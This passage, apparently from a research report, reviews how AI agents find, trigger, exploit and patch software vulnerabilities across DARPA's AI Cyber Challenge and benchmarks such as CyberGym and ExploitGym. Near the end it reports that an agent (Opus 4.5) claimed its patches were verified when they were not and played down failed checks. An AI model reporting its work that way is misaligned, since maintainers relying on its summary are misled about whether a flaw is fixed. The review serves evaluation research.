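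Unfamiliarity with the code seems to be one cause of incorrect fixes. Yin and colleagues found that the developers and reviewers of such fixes usually knew too little about the code, and that 27 per cent of the fixes came from developers who had never touched the files. An agent opening a repository for the first time is similarly unfamiliar with the code, although it can read the files far faster than a person.

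Those figures cover bugs of every kind. For security flaws, Google's Project Zero, a team that studies vulnerabilities, looked at zero-day exploits from 2020, which used flaws that the software's makers had not yet fixed. It classified one in four as slight variations on previously disclosed flaws, and concluded that more thorough patches could have prevented them. But this is a share of exploits rather than patches, and a few bad patches could lead to many exploits if attackers deliberately look for incomplete fixes.

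Even a developer's official fix may be a poor standard for judging agents. Shen and colleagues audited the reference patch for every task in PatchBench and found that commits labelled as security fixes did not always remove the root cause. They dropped those tasks, but a benchmark without this audit may grade agents against a faulty patch.

The human error rate depends on how hard people look for mistakes, so no single figure serves for every comparison with the agents' results. Yin and colleagues counted fixes whose faults had already affected users, which came to about a fifth. Jiang and colleagues searched for inputs that would defeat each patch and found them for seven of 16. If fuzzing shows that 40 per cent of an agent's patches are incomplete, the figure from Jiang and colleagues is the fairer comparison, even though it comes from a small sample.

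### When the crash is the harness's fault

A fuzzer usually can't run a software library by itself. It needs a harness, a small program that passes each generated input to the code under test. The choice of harness affects what the fuzzer finds. Hazimeh and colleagues tested the same bug in libtiff, an image library, through a general-purpose command-line tool and through a harness written for fuzzing. The fuzzers reached the bug fairly quickly both ways, but every fuzzer triggered it sooner with the purpose-built harness. They concluded that experts on a program are best placed to write its harnesses.

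Language models can also write harnesses, so fuzzers can test code that no expert has time for. But a harness can contain mistakes. Suppose the photo program's reader now has the correct length check, and a model writes a harness that skips the reader and passes captions straight to the display function. The fuzzer soon tries a 20-byte caption with a stated length of 5,000, and the sanitizer reports a bad read. The memory error is real, but no photo file can cause it, because the reader would reject the file. So although sanitizers very rarely report false memory errors, claims of vulnerabilities based on their reports may be wrong more often.

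Reviewers can filter out such crashes by looking for a complete photo file that causes the same fault when the whole program opens it. If one exists, the finding is real, but a failed search does not prove that the harness caused the crash. Reviewers can also check whether the harness follows the library's rules, such as a requirement that the caller supply the true length. This works well if the developers wrote those rules down. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether the caller or the library was responsible for the check, because the sanitizer's report does not show which.

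## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and scored systems on finding, confirming and patching flaws. In the final, seven autonomous systems tried to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs. DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. The AI Cyber Challenge's winning team explains in *ATLANTIS* (2025) that the earlier contest used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture, while the later one used real software.

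### How the final worked

The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction, so nobody could restart a system that had crashed.

Zhang and colleagues, who studied the contest using its full database, count 48 scored projects from 24 repositories, 14 in C and 10 in Java. They included curl, which transfers data, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. In 16 projects the systems had to search the whole repository, and in the other 32 they examined a proposed change. All seven systems ran fuzzers, and all seven used language models to write patches. (The study's authors include organisers of the contest and members of three competing teams, among them the winner, Team Atlanta.)

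The systems could make four kinds of submission:

| Submission | What it had to provide | Points |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | An input that makes the program fail, for example by crashing | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Report assessment | A verdict on whether a code-analysis tool's report describes a real flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A grouping of the PoV, patch or report that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

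Immediate submissions earned full points and last-minute ones earned half. The organisers gave patches more points than PoVs because a patch saves a developer more work.

The penalty for inaccuracy rose slowly. If r is the share of a system's submissions on a project that were right, the published penalties fit a score multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)^4. A system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6 per cent of its score, so a team could risk making doubtful submissions. The finalists disagreed about how much risk to take, according to interviews described in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025).

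Systems earned no points for noticing a flaw that they could neither trigger nor patch. In the results, a "found" flaw is one that a system confirmed with an input. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether agents are better at suspecting flaws than at confirming them, but they are more useful for comparing confirmation with patching. Flaws would have been harder to prove in five further projects that had no fuzzing harnesses, but AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) treats such projects as unscored research.

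### What the systems found and fixed

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 of those, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They therefore found 86 per cent of the flaws and patched about 80 per cent of those they found. DARPA's announcement gives the patching rate as 68 per cent "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 68 per cent is 43 out of all 63.

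In the semifinal, held in August 2024, the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37 per cent) and patched 15 of those 22 (68 per cent). Finding improved much more than patching between the two rounds, but the flaws and the rules were different. In the semifinal, a system needed its own proof of vulnerability (PoV) before it could score with a patch, which held back systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws.

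These totals overstate what any individual system achieved, because a flaw counts as found or patched if any one of the seven did so. The planted flaws may also have been easier than real ones. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, basing them on past bugs, so that the language models would not have seen them in training. A few were artificial backdoors with a telltale label, and a system could fix these by deleting the code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the contest tested systems more on handling many different projects than on solving hard problems.

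Some sources say 70 flaws were planted. Andrew Carney, the programme manager, used that figure at the award ceremony (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*), which made the shares found and patched 77 and 61 per cent. DARPA later reviewed the count and corrected it to 63, but the numbers found and patched did not change.

The systems also discovered real flaws that nobody had planted, but the sources still disagree on how many. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, with patches for 12. Neither explains the difference. DARPA announced its figures on the day of the awards, while it was still reporting the flaws to maintainers, and Zhang and colleagues used data that the organisers continued to update. Later checks may have identified more of the crashes as separate flaws. By either count, the systems patched a smaller share of the real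 flaws they found (61 or 48 per cent) than of the planted ones.

All 11 patches in DARPA's count were for Java programs, although six of the 18 real flaws were in C. DARPA reports similar success in both languages on the planted flaws, so the lack of C patches for real flaws does not show that the systems could not repair C. The sample of real C flaws is also small, and maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six. Nobody has published an explanation for the gap. According to Carney's slides, the teams produced three of the Java patches without a PoV.

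### How breakdowns distorted the scores

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, almost 80 per cent more than Trail of Bits' 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to stability. Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori were competitive early on but gained few points later, most likely because of a Wireshark project whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse, which came last, lost its central scheduler when the machine ran out of memory.

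The scores can understate a system's ability to fix flaws. The team 42-b3yond-6ug submitted 41 correct PoVs but only three correct patches. In its own analysis, the team found that it had lost most of its patching points because of a bug in the software that submitted its patches.

Breakdowns and time limits also explain some of the flaws that no system patched. In later laboratory tests, simple patching agents fixed nine of these flaws when they received the PoV and had no other work to do. Team Atlanta's system contained one of those agents but gave it only 30 minutes per flaw. For one flaw, building Wireshark took most of that time. The rate of 43 out of 54 therefore probably understates how well the models could write patches, at least by the contest's standard for a good patch.

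### Confirming a flaw with an input

Ordinary fuzzing accounts for some of the success in finding flaws. When Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer without any language model, it triggered 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter rules. Comparing the contest's finding and patching totals therefore partly means comparing fuzzers with language models.

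The language models still helped a good deal. Six of the systems each triggered between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, and together they triggered 22 different ones. Of these, 15 were in proposed changes, where the system already knew roughly where to look. Zhang and colleagues credit the models with working out from the source code what a valid input looks like, and with satisfying conditions that random changes to an input would almost never meet.

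Systems also failed to confirm flaws that the fuzzer could trigger. One flaw in systemd, a program that manages Linux services, caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran it once, detected no crash and discarded a valid PoV. A flaw in the video decoder dav1d required a different sanitizer from the usual one, and only Trail of Bits' system handled it correctly. In the network tool shadowsocks, a single function contained five separate flaws, which several systems merged into one. Fuzzing researchers had found years earlier that stack hashes could merge separate flaws in the same way. In each case the error arose in the software around the model, which applied the wrong test or misinterpreted its result.

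A PoV also doesn't show that a project's maintainers would consider the failure a security problem. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation that took part in the programme, suggests that such systems should check the project's documentation to see whether the project accepts issues of that type as security bugs.

### Judging reports from other tools

The report assessments came closest to testing judgement on its own. During the final, the organisers sent out 13 reports written in the style of a code-analysis tool. Each named a file, a region of code and a supposed weakness. Eight of the 13 described real flaws.

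The teams approached this task in very different ways. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits declared a report valid only if its location matched a crash they had already produced. They never declared one invalid, since the lack of a crash proves little. Trail of Bits submitted one verdict, which was right. Team Atlanta submitted eight and got two wrong, because it matched false reports to crashes that its PoVs had triggered through other, real flaws.

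Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug mostly asked a language model to judge whether each report was valid. Shellphish was right on nine of the 13 reports and 42-b3yond-6ug on ten. A system that called every report valid would have been right on eight. Thirteen reports are too few to measure a difference this small, so the results don't establish whether the models could judge reports.

### How accurate the patches were

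The official scoring shows how many of each team's submissions were correct, excluding duplicates. In the table below, "Fuzzing Brain" stands for the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain.

| Team, in order of final score | PoVs submitted | PoVs correct | Patches submitted | Patches correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 100% | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 31 | 90.3% | 24 | 79.2% |
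| Theori | 55 | 61.8% | 63 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 35 | 80.0% | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 31 | 90.3% | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 45 | 91.1% | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 100% | 3 | 33.3% |

Every team except Shellphish was more accurate with PoVs than with patches. Across all seven teams, 203 of 241 PoVs (84 per cent) and 99 of 202 patches (49 per cent) were correct. Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted most of the patches. Without those two teams, 93 per cent of PoVs and 82 per cent of patches were correct.

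The gap is what we would expect from the logical argument. A system could run its own PoV before submitting it and observe the same crash the judges would, but a patch had to stop every PoV that any team had found for the flaw, including ones the patch's author had never seen.

Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's low rates came mostly from bursts of wrong patches on one or two projects. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the two systems generated many patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates. Without its accuracy penalty, Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits.

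Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse had the three lowest accuracy rates, and they were the only teams whose systems would submit a patch for a flaw they had not managed to trigger. Patching without a PoV may explain the low rates, but so may redundant submissions, because these were also the only three systems that did not work out the smallest set of patches that covered all their PoVs. The published results don't show how much each contributed. Patching without a PoV can succeed, as the three real Java flaws show.

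The more accurate systems tended to check patches in more ways before submitting them, such as testing each patch on several PoVs, fuzzing the patched program for a few minutes, or asking a language model to criticise the patch. Shellphish fuzzed for five minutes and had no patch rejected, although it submitted only 11. Zhang and colleagues did not switch these checks off one at a time, so each check's contribution is unknown.

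Of 99 bundles, 91 were correct. Seven of the eight failures occurred because the patch didn't work, and the other was a mismatch between the bundled items. Zhang and colleagues conclude that patch quality was the practical bottleneck. That is fair, but the patch was the part most likely to be wrong, because most bundles paired it with the PoV that the system had used to write it. Only seven of the 99 bundles had a patch that didn't work, which suggests that teams mostly bundled patches they had good reason to trust.

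### Patches that passed every automatic check

The contest's accuracy rates depend on how well its scoring detected bad patches. To investigate how much automatic checks miss, Zhang and colleagues ran two agents in the laboratory on all 63 planted flaws. The agents were Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model trained before the organisers created the flaws.

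For each flaw, the agent received a working PoV, the sanitizer's report and the stack trace. It had three runs, with up to three patches in each. Two experts then examined the patches that passed the usual automatic checks (the build, the PoV and the project's tests).

Claude Code produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but the experts found that 20 of those patches (38 per cent) were wrong. MultiRetrieval produced passing patches for 57 flaws, of which 26 (46 per cent) were wrong. Based on the automatic checks alone, Claude Code would have appeared to fix 84 per cent of the flaws, when it actually fixed 52 per cent. MultiRetrieval would have appeared to be the better agent, although it fixed 31 flaws and Claude Code fixed 33.

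Reviewing the patches also cost far more than producing them. Claude Code's entire run cost about $120 in model fees, while checking the results took a person-week.

One of the Wireshark flaws resembles the caption bug in the photo program. A network packet contains a field for its own length, which an attacker can falsify. Some patches used this value instead of a length that Wireshark had verified. The agents had correctly identified that the length mattered, but not which of the two lengths was trustworthy.

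Other patches fixed only the reported crash. When a Java program got stuck in an endless loop, agents often added a fixed limit on repetitions without fixing the cause. In mongoose, a networking library, the sanitizer's report listed the original source files, so agents patched those and missed a combined file that contained the same code.

Some patches removed the flaw but broke other behaviour in the program. In the image library libavif, one patch produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels used in colour conversion. In a Java library for compressed files, another patch rewrote links inside an archive when it only needed to check that they were safe. The projects' tests covered neither behaviour. A few patches introduced new bugs, including a memory leak.

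Zhang and colleagues compare these error rates with the contest, where 16 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches and 21 per cent of Trail of Bits' were wrong, and conclude that the best contest systems did much better. They probably did, since the seven contest systems together fixed 16 flaws that neither laboratory agent had fixed correctly. But the rates were measured differently. The contest's come from official scoring of everything the teams submitted, while the laboratory's come from experts reading patches that had already passed the tests. A similar review of the contest's winning patches might have found more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests better evaluate whether patches are semantically correct.

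The contest systems and the laboratory agents failed to patch the same seven Java flaws, four of which were endless loops. A memory error usually comes with a stack trace that leads towards the faulty code, but a program that never finishes gives little indication of where the fault is. Patching ability in these experiments therefore depended heavily on the evidence that came with the finding. Another of the seven flaws was a search pattern that took extremely long to run on certain text, and fixing it required the agent to reason about the worst possible input.

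### Newer agents on the same flaws

In February 2026, members of Team Atlanta, the winning team, repeated the laboratory test with newer models. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers ten combinations of four scaffolds and five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each combination ran once on each of the 63 flaws, with up to three attempts per run, and received the error messages when an attempt failed. The team then reviewed all 630 patches by hand.

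The best combinations of model and scaffold fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. The weakest fixed about 36. For the best combinations, about 80 per cent of the patches that passed the automatic checks were correct, up from about 62 per cent. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of scaffold.

The automatic checks would have missed most of this progress. If the 45 correct patches made up 80 per cent of those that passed, about 56 passed, compared with 53 for Claude Code and 57 for MultiRetrieval in the earlier test. The newer agents hardly improved at passing the checks, but the patches that passed were much more often correct. The improvement may be larger than it looks, because the earlier figures combine the best results of three runs. On the other hand, the newer models might have been trained on some of the contest's material,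 although Team Atlanta had not yet published the full data on the flaws.

The team found 145 patches that passed every automatic check but were wrong or at least disputed, and sorted them by type of mistake. Some patches appear in more than one row.

| Mistake | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke the program's normal behaviour | 55 |
| Stopped the symptom but left the root cause | 38 |
| Added a check in the right place that was too weak | 28 |
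| Relied on the wrong function or type of data | 15 |
| Chose an unsuitable kind of defence | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed about whether the patch was wrong | 4 |

These counts only partly support the theoretical prediction that agents would be more likely to miss damage to normal behaviour than a remaining flaw. Damage to normal behaviour is the largest group, but the next four groups, in which some or all of the flaw usually remains, total 96. Rerunning a single PoV, even with a sanitizer enabled, was evidently a weak test of whether the flaw was gone.

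Team Atlanta also tested whether an agent could recognise the better patches. It gave GitHub's Copilot, running GPT-5.3 Codex, three to ten patches for the same flaw, all of which had passed the automatic checks, and asked it to choose, without any further tests, the one most likely to be correct. On flaws where at least one patch was wrong, its choices were correct more often than any single agent's patches for nearly every group size, and tied with the best agent's for the rest. Choosing among three patches worked about as well as choosing among ten and cost much less.

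So an agent could detect some mistakes that the tests had missed. Team Atlanta suggests that comparing the patches helped, because a patch that only suppresses a crash looks worse beside one that fixes the cause. But the agent always had to choose a patch, so the experiment did not measure whether it would have rejected them all when none was correct.

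## Benchmarks that test finding, proving and fixing on the same flaws

In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems' patches were wrong more often than their proofs of vulnerability. But those accuracy rates covered only what the systems submitted, so missed flaws did not lower them, and ordinary fuzzers did some of the finding. Several benchmarks test agents on a fixed set of real flaws and count every failure. Their results mostly contradict the claim that agents are worse at verifying fixes than at finding flaws, because agents fix many more of the flaws than they find.

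### One set of flaws, two tasks

Shi and colleagues' benchmark, CyberGym-E2E, contains 920 real flaws from 139 open-source projects, nearly all written in C or C++. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz's records, and a sanitizer can detect each one. The median codebase has about 613,000 lines, while the developers' median fix changes seven lines in one file.

For each flaw, Shi and colleagues searched the project's history for the change that first stopped OSS-Fuzz's PoC from working. They used an agent to find and run the developers' tests. Experts then checked that these tests ran properly and covered the vulnerable code, and rejected about a quarter of the candidates that reached them.

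In the patch-only task, the agent starts with the PoC and the crash log. In the end-to-end task, it starts with only the code and build tools, and it succeeds if its PoC crashes the program, its patch stops that crash and the project's tests still pass. A fourth check tests whether the patch also stops the crash from OSS-Fuzz's original PoC. This check doesn't affect success, because an agent may find and fix a real flaw other than the recorded one.

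The table gives the results as percentages of all tasks, except in the last column. The first four rows cover an initial set of 615 flaws, and the others cover all 920. Agents had 90 minutes and $10 of model usage per task, except in the last row, which had no spending cap.

| Model | Patched, given the PoC | Found and triggered a flaw | Found, triggered and patched | Share of triggered flaws patched |
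|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4 | 18.1 | 10.6 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3 | 24.9 | 19.2 | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6 | 29.6 | 22.6 | 76% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5 | 30.2 | 20.7 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 47.4 | 43.8 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cap | 85.8 | 66.3 | 62.6 | 94% |

GPT-5.4 patched 87.1 per cent of the flaws when it had the PoC, but found and triggered a flaw unaided in only 67.9 per cent of tasks. Once it had a PoC of its own, it almost always produced a patch that passed. The gap was much wider for the older models. Opus 4.5 patched 82.3 per cent of the flaws but found one in only 24.9 per cent of tasks. From such results, Shi and colleagues conclude that discovery, rather than patching, is the main bottleneck.

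The older models are a slight exception to this, as the last column shows. They failed to patch between 23 and 41 per cent of the flaws they had triggered. Some may have failed because they reached the spending cap, as more than half of Opus 4.5's runs did. The newer models patched almost all the flaws they triggered, at least by the benchmark's own checks.

Removing the cap also gives the clearest evidence for the bottleneck. Without it, Opus 4.6 found and triggered a flaw in 66.3 per cent of tasks, up from 39.7, but its patch-only score rose by less than two points. Finding flaws depends heavily on how much searching an agent can pay for, whereas patching a known crash costs so little that extra money hardly helps.

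Models that are good at finding flaws aren't always good at patching them. GPT-5.2-Codex was the best of the older models at finding flaws and the worst at patching. The scaffold also affects how many flaws a model finds. Sonnet 4.5 found about half as many in OpenHands as in Claude Code. Shi and colleagues attribute this to OpenHands reading whole files, which fills up the model's working memory.

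The two tasks do not strictly test the same flaws, because any flaw counts in the end-to-end task. Only 22.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's end-to-end attempts also passed the fourth check, so about two-thirds of its successful patches left the original crash in place. Shi and colleagues infer that the agents had fixed other flaws. That is probably right in most cases, but an incomplete patch for the recorded flaw would also fail the fourth check. Counting only the recorded flaws would widen the gap between patching and finding to 87 against 22 per cent, but this would be unfair to the end-to-end agent, which was not told which flaw to look for.

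Models may also have seen these old flaws in training. Opus 4.5 did about equally well on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended (19.4 and 18.8 per cent). GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7 per cent on the earlier flaws to 13.0 per cent on the later ones. That drop was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to leave some doubt about whether having seen the flaws helped.

### An earlier test with flaws that don't crash

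*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found the same order among flaws of other kinds. It covers 40 flaws, from 25 systems, that had earned people bug bounties, the rewards that organisations pay for reports of vulnerabilities. The bounties ranged from $10 to $30,485.

One flaw let any user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, delete another user's project because the program never checked who owned it. A sanitizer would not detect this, so for each flaw the researchers wrote an exploit, a script to verify that the exploit had worked, and checks that the rest of the system still worked.

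They set three tasks for each flaw:

- *Detect*: find any flaw in the system and write an exploit for it. The exploit usually counts if it works on the current version and fails on a version in which the researchers have fixed one of the known flaws.
- *Exploit*: write an exploit for a flaw described in a bug report. For Lunary, this meant deleting a particular project from the wrong account.
- *Patch*: change the code so that the researchers' exploit fails and the health checks still pass.

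The exploit task is closer to confirming a finding than its name suggests. Zhang, Ji and colleagues compare it to an organisation reproducing a bug report to check whether the report is true.

With up to three attempts per task, the best scores among eight agents were 12.5 per cent for detecting, 67.5 per cent for exploiting and 90 per cent for patching. All eight did far worse at detecting than at either of the other tasks. Whether they were better at patching than at exploiting depended on the scaffold, as the results for two models show:

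| Model and scaffold | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 in Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3 in the researchers' own scaffold | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the researchers' own scaffold | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The researchers' scaffold let the model do little besides run shell commands. Codex and Claude Code also have tools for reading and editing files, and Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest these helped with patches but not with exploits. So the large lead for patching seems to come partly from years of work on coding tools. Detection scores were low in every scaffold, so a difference in tools doesn't explain them.

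Refusals make the comparison slightly less fair. OpenAI's o3, running in Codex, declined to continue in 14.1 per cent of cases, and models presumably refuse to attack more often than they refuse to repair. Refusals could explain some of the gap between its scores for exploiting flaws (47.5 per cent) and fixing them (90 per cent), but they could hardly explain the gap between finding flaws (12.5 per cent) and fixing them.

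### Reproducing a flaw from its description

To test confirmation separately, a benchmark has to tell the agent what the flaw is. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,507 flaws from 188 projects, again from OSS-Fuzz. In the main task, the agent receives the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw and has to write a PoC, which it can run and revise. The PoC counts if it sets off a sanitizer in the vulnerable version of the program but not in the version with the developers' fix, which shows that it triggers the described flaw.

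Wang, Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that security experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. In their first tests, GPT-5 with extended reasoning had the best result, 22.0 per cent.

Scores have since risen so far that the task has nearly stopped being useful. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the general public, reached 83.1 per cent in April 2026. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5 and 85.6 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version meant for authorised security work. By August, the security company depthfirst called the task close to saturation in *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026).

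The website Tech Jacks Solutions warns against treating the rise as exact, because the early results came from a sample of 300 flaws and the Mythos Preview result from all 1,507. But the scores it lists from Anthropic's own tests also rise steeply, from 51 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 83.1 per cent for Mythos Preview.

This is strong evidence against the claim that agents are poor at confirming findings, but only for memory errors that someone has described well. The descriptions are a real help because they typically give the approximate location, the type of error and the root cause. Wang, Shi and colleagues produced them by having a language model rephrase the developers' notes on their fixes, and dropped any flaw whose notes were too vague. An agent following up its own suspicion has no such description, and its idea of the root cause may be wrong.

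Every flaw description in CyberGym is also accurate, so an agent never has to decide that a report is mistaken. When real flaws are rare, most of the work in triage is identifying mistaken reports.

Some of the agents' inputs still crashed programs after the developers' official fix. By examining these inputs, Wang, Shi and colleagues identified 17 incomplete patches (18 according to the paper's abstract) and 10 previously unknown flaws. The agents were not trying to test the patches, but the result supports the idea that agents good at finding flaws can also expose bad patches.

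### Turning a flaw into a working attack

Agents have had much more trouble showing that a flaw can be exploited than triggering it. In ExploitGym, Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave agents 898 real flaws, each with an input that triggered it. To succeed, an agent had to run code with privileges it should not have had and prove it by retrieving a secret value. A second agent then checked that the attack had used the intended flaw.

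With two hours per flaw and common defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws (17 per cent), GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13 per cent) and GPT-5.4 exploited 54 (6 per cent). Ordinary programs accounted for 520 of the flaws, most of them from CyberGym's collection, and GPT-5.4 exploited 38 of these (7 per cent). On similar flaws in CyberGym-E2E, the same model triggered a flaw in 68 per cent of tasks and patched 87 per cent. Some of the 520 may be impossible to exploit, because fuzzers collect crashes whether or not an attacker could use them, so even a perfect agent might score well below 100 per cent.

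*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) recorded how far agents got before they failed. It used 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with all of V8's normal defences on. Agents received the developers' patch but no PoC. The eight publicly available models reached the faulty code for nearly every flaw. They often triggered a crash, but rarely for flaws in V8's compiler. Among these eight, only GPT-5.5 gained full control, and only on one flaw, while Mythos Preview did so on 18.

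GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had scored almost the same on CyberGym. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that scores on many earlier benchmarks were too close to the maximum to reveal the difference between the two models. A model's skill at finding flaws can also differ from its skill at exploiting them. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

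Exploitation scores later rose. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. OpenAI was concerned that its models might have learned about old flaws in training, so it built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws of the previous three months. On that version, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 per cent, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5 per cent, down from 78.5 per cent on the original. The newer flaws may be harder, but drops this large suggest that GPT-6 Astra's 100 per cent overstates how well it can exploit flaws it has never seen.

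Test conditions also affect these figures. GPT-5.5 solved 13 per cent of ExploitGym in the original study, but Machine Heart reported 25.95 per cent for the same model a month later. Progress can be measured reliably only by comparing results from the same set-up, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol (30.3 per cent on ExploitGym) and GPT-6 Astra.

These newer models still struggle to find flaws in targets that nobody has prepared for them. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no known route to success. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the three lower levels of difficulty, but that most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and neither model solved any at the top level.

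### Why "finding" in these tests includes proving

Like the AI Cyber Challenge, CyberGym-E2E gives no credit for a correct suspicion that the agent can't prove. It also doesn't penalize false suspicions, so an agent that suspects fifty functions in the photo program and triggers a fault in one gets full credit for finding that flaw.

An agent can therefore score low on finding either because it overlooked the flaw or because it saw the flaw and failed to prove it. Shi and colleagues found both when they read 200 runs of Opus 4.5. In some runs, the agent located the vulnerable code but could not work out how to get an input there. In others, it gave up after a few wrong guesses. They don't say how common each was. If the agent often located the code but couldn't reach it, part of what they call a discovery bottleneck is a bottleneck in confirmation, as the claim predicts.

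When given a description of what was wrong and roughly where, Opus 4.5 triggered 51 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, so difficulty with triggering must have been a large part of that model's trouble. Models that score above 80 per cent on CyberGym have much less difficulty triggering a well-described memory error, so their remaining failures are more likely to come from not noticing the flaw or not understanding it properly. This comparison is only a rough indication, because the two benchmarks use different sets of flaws and different budgets.

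depthfirst tried to measure the false suspicions that crash-based scoring leaves out. Its benchmark asks agents to audit whole codebases, and for 27 of the audits it estimates what share of the reported findings are real. Models that found more of the known flaws also tended to report more false ones. Many of the false reports looked plausible in the vulnerable code alone but needed unlikely conditions or misunderstood which parts of a system trusted each other. In one, an agent saw that two web applications could run in the same process and reported that one could end up serving the other's stored pages. It never verified this, and the report was wrong.

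This is the behaviour the claim describes, and it appears in some of the same models that do well on CyberGym. But depthfirst sells security tools and included its own model in the comparison, and 27 audits is a small sample. The agents also didn't have to prove the flaws they reported. An agent given a sanitizer and told to submit only working PoCs could discard most false suspicions about memory errors before reporting them.

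### Why the patching scores may be too generous

The crash log helps greatly in the patch-only task, because it often provides most of the information needed to find the right place to edit. Finding that place is much of the work, since half of the developers' fixes are no more than seven lines long. The gap between 87 and 68 per cent therefore reflects the value of the crash log as well as the difference between patching and finding.

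The patch-only task is still realistic, because a maintainer who receives a good report also has the PoC and the log. The score is therefore a fair guide to how agents might help with a backlog of confirmed crashes, but a poor guide to flaws like the one in Lunary, which leave no crash log.

Agents could also run the benchmark's validation script as they worked, and their instructions told them to. An agent could revise a rejected patch and try again until it ran out of time or money. An agent that couldn't judge its own patches could still do well this way.

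The checker accepts some wrong patches. Shi and colleagues found a small fraction of "shallow" patches, which added a guard where the sanitizer had reported the crash but left the defect in place, like the length check in the photo program's display function. These patches counted as successes, and the paper doesn't give an exact figure for them. It advises people to treat agents' patches as candidates for review.

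In Team Atlanta's tests on the AI Cyber Challenge flaws, about a fifth of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, even for the best agents. If the same share of GPT-5.4's passing patches in CyberGym-E2E were wrong, its patching score would fall from 87 to about 70 per cent, almost level with its score for finding. The finding score would not need a similar correction, because a PoC that triggers a sanitizer is very rarely a false alarm.

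Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) checks patches more strictly, by comparing each patched program with the maintainers' fixed version on inputs the agent never sees. It has 60 tasks in which agents find and trigger a flaw without a description, and 56 in which they patch a flaw given the PoC and crash report. In November 2026 the best model, Wonder, had a combined score of 80.36 per cent. The combined score doesn't show which half was harder, and refusals distort the ranking because they count as failures. OpenAI states in its announcement that the released version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write PoCs, which most likely explains why it scored only 41.07 per cent. Any benchmark that counts refusals as failures will tend to make models look worse at finding flaws than at fixing them.

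### Patches that agents said they had verified

In some of its failed runs, Opus 4.5 reported that its patch worked without verifying it, although it had the validation script and instructions to use it. In others, it emphasised the steps that had worked and played down the checks that had failed. Shi and colleagues don't say how many runs had these problems, and Opus 4.5 is older than the models with the best scores.

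These false claims did not affect the benchmark's scores, but they would matter to a maintainer who received only the patch and the agent's summary. For the photo program, the summary might say that the caption bug was fixed and all tests had passed, even though the agent had never rerun the program on the faulty photo.

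## What happens to AI-written security patches under stricter checks

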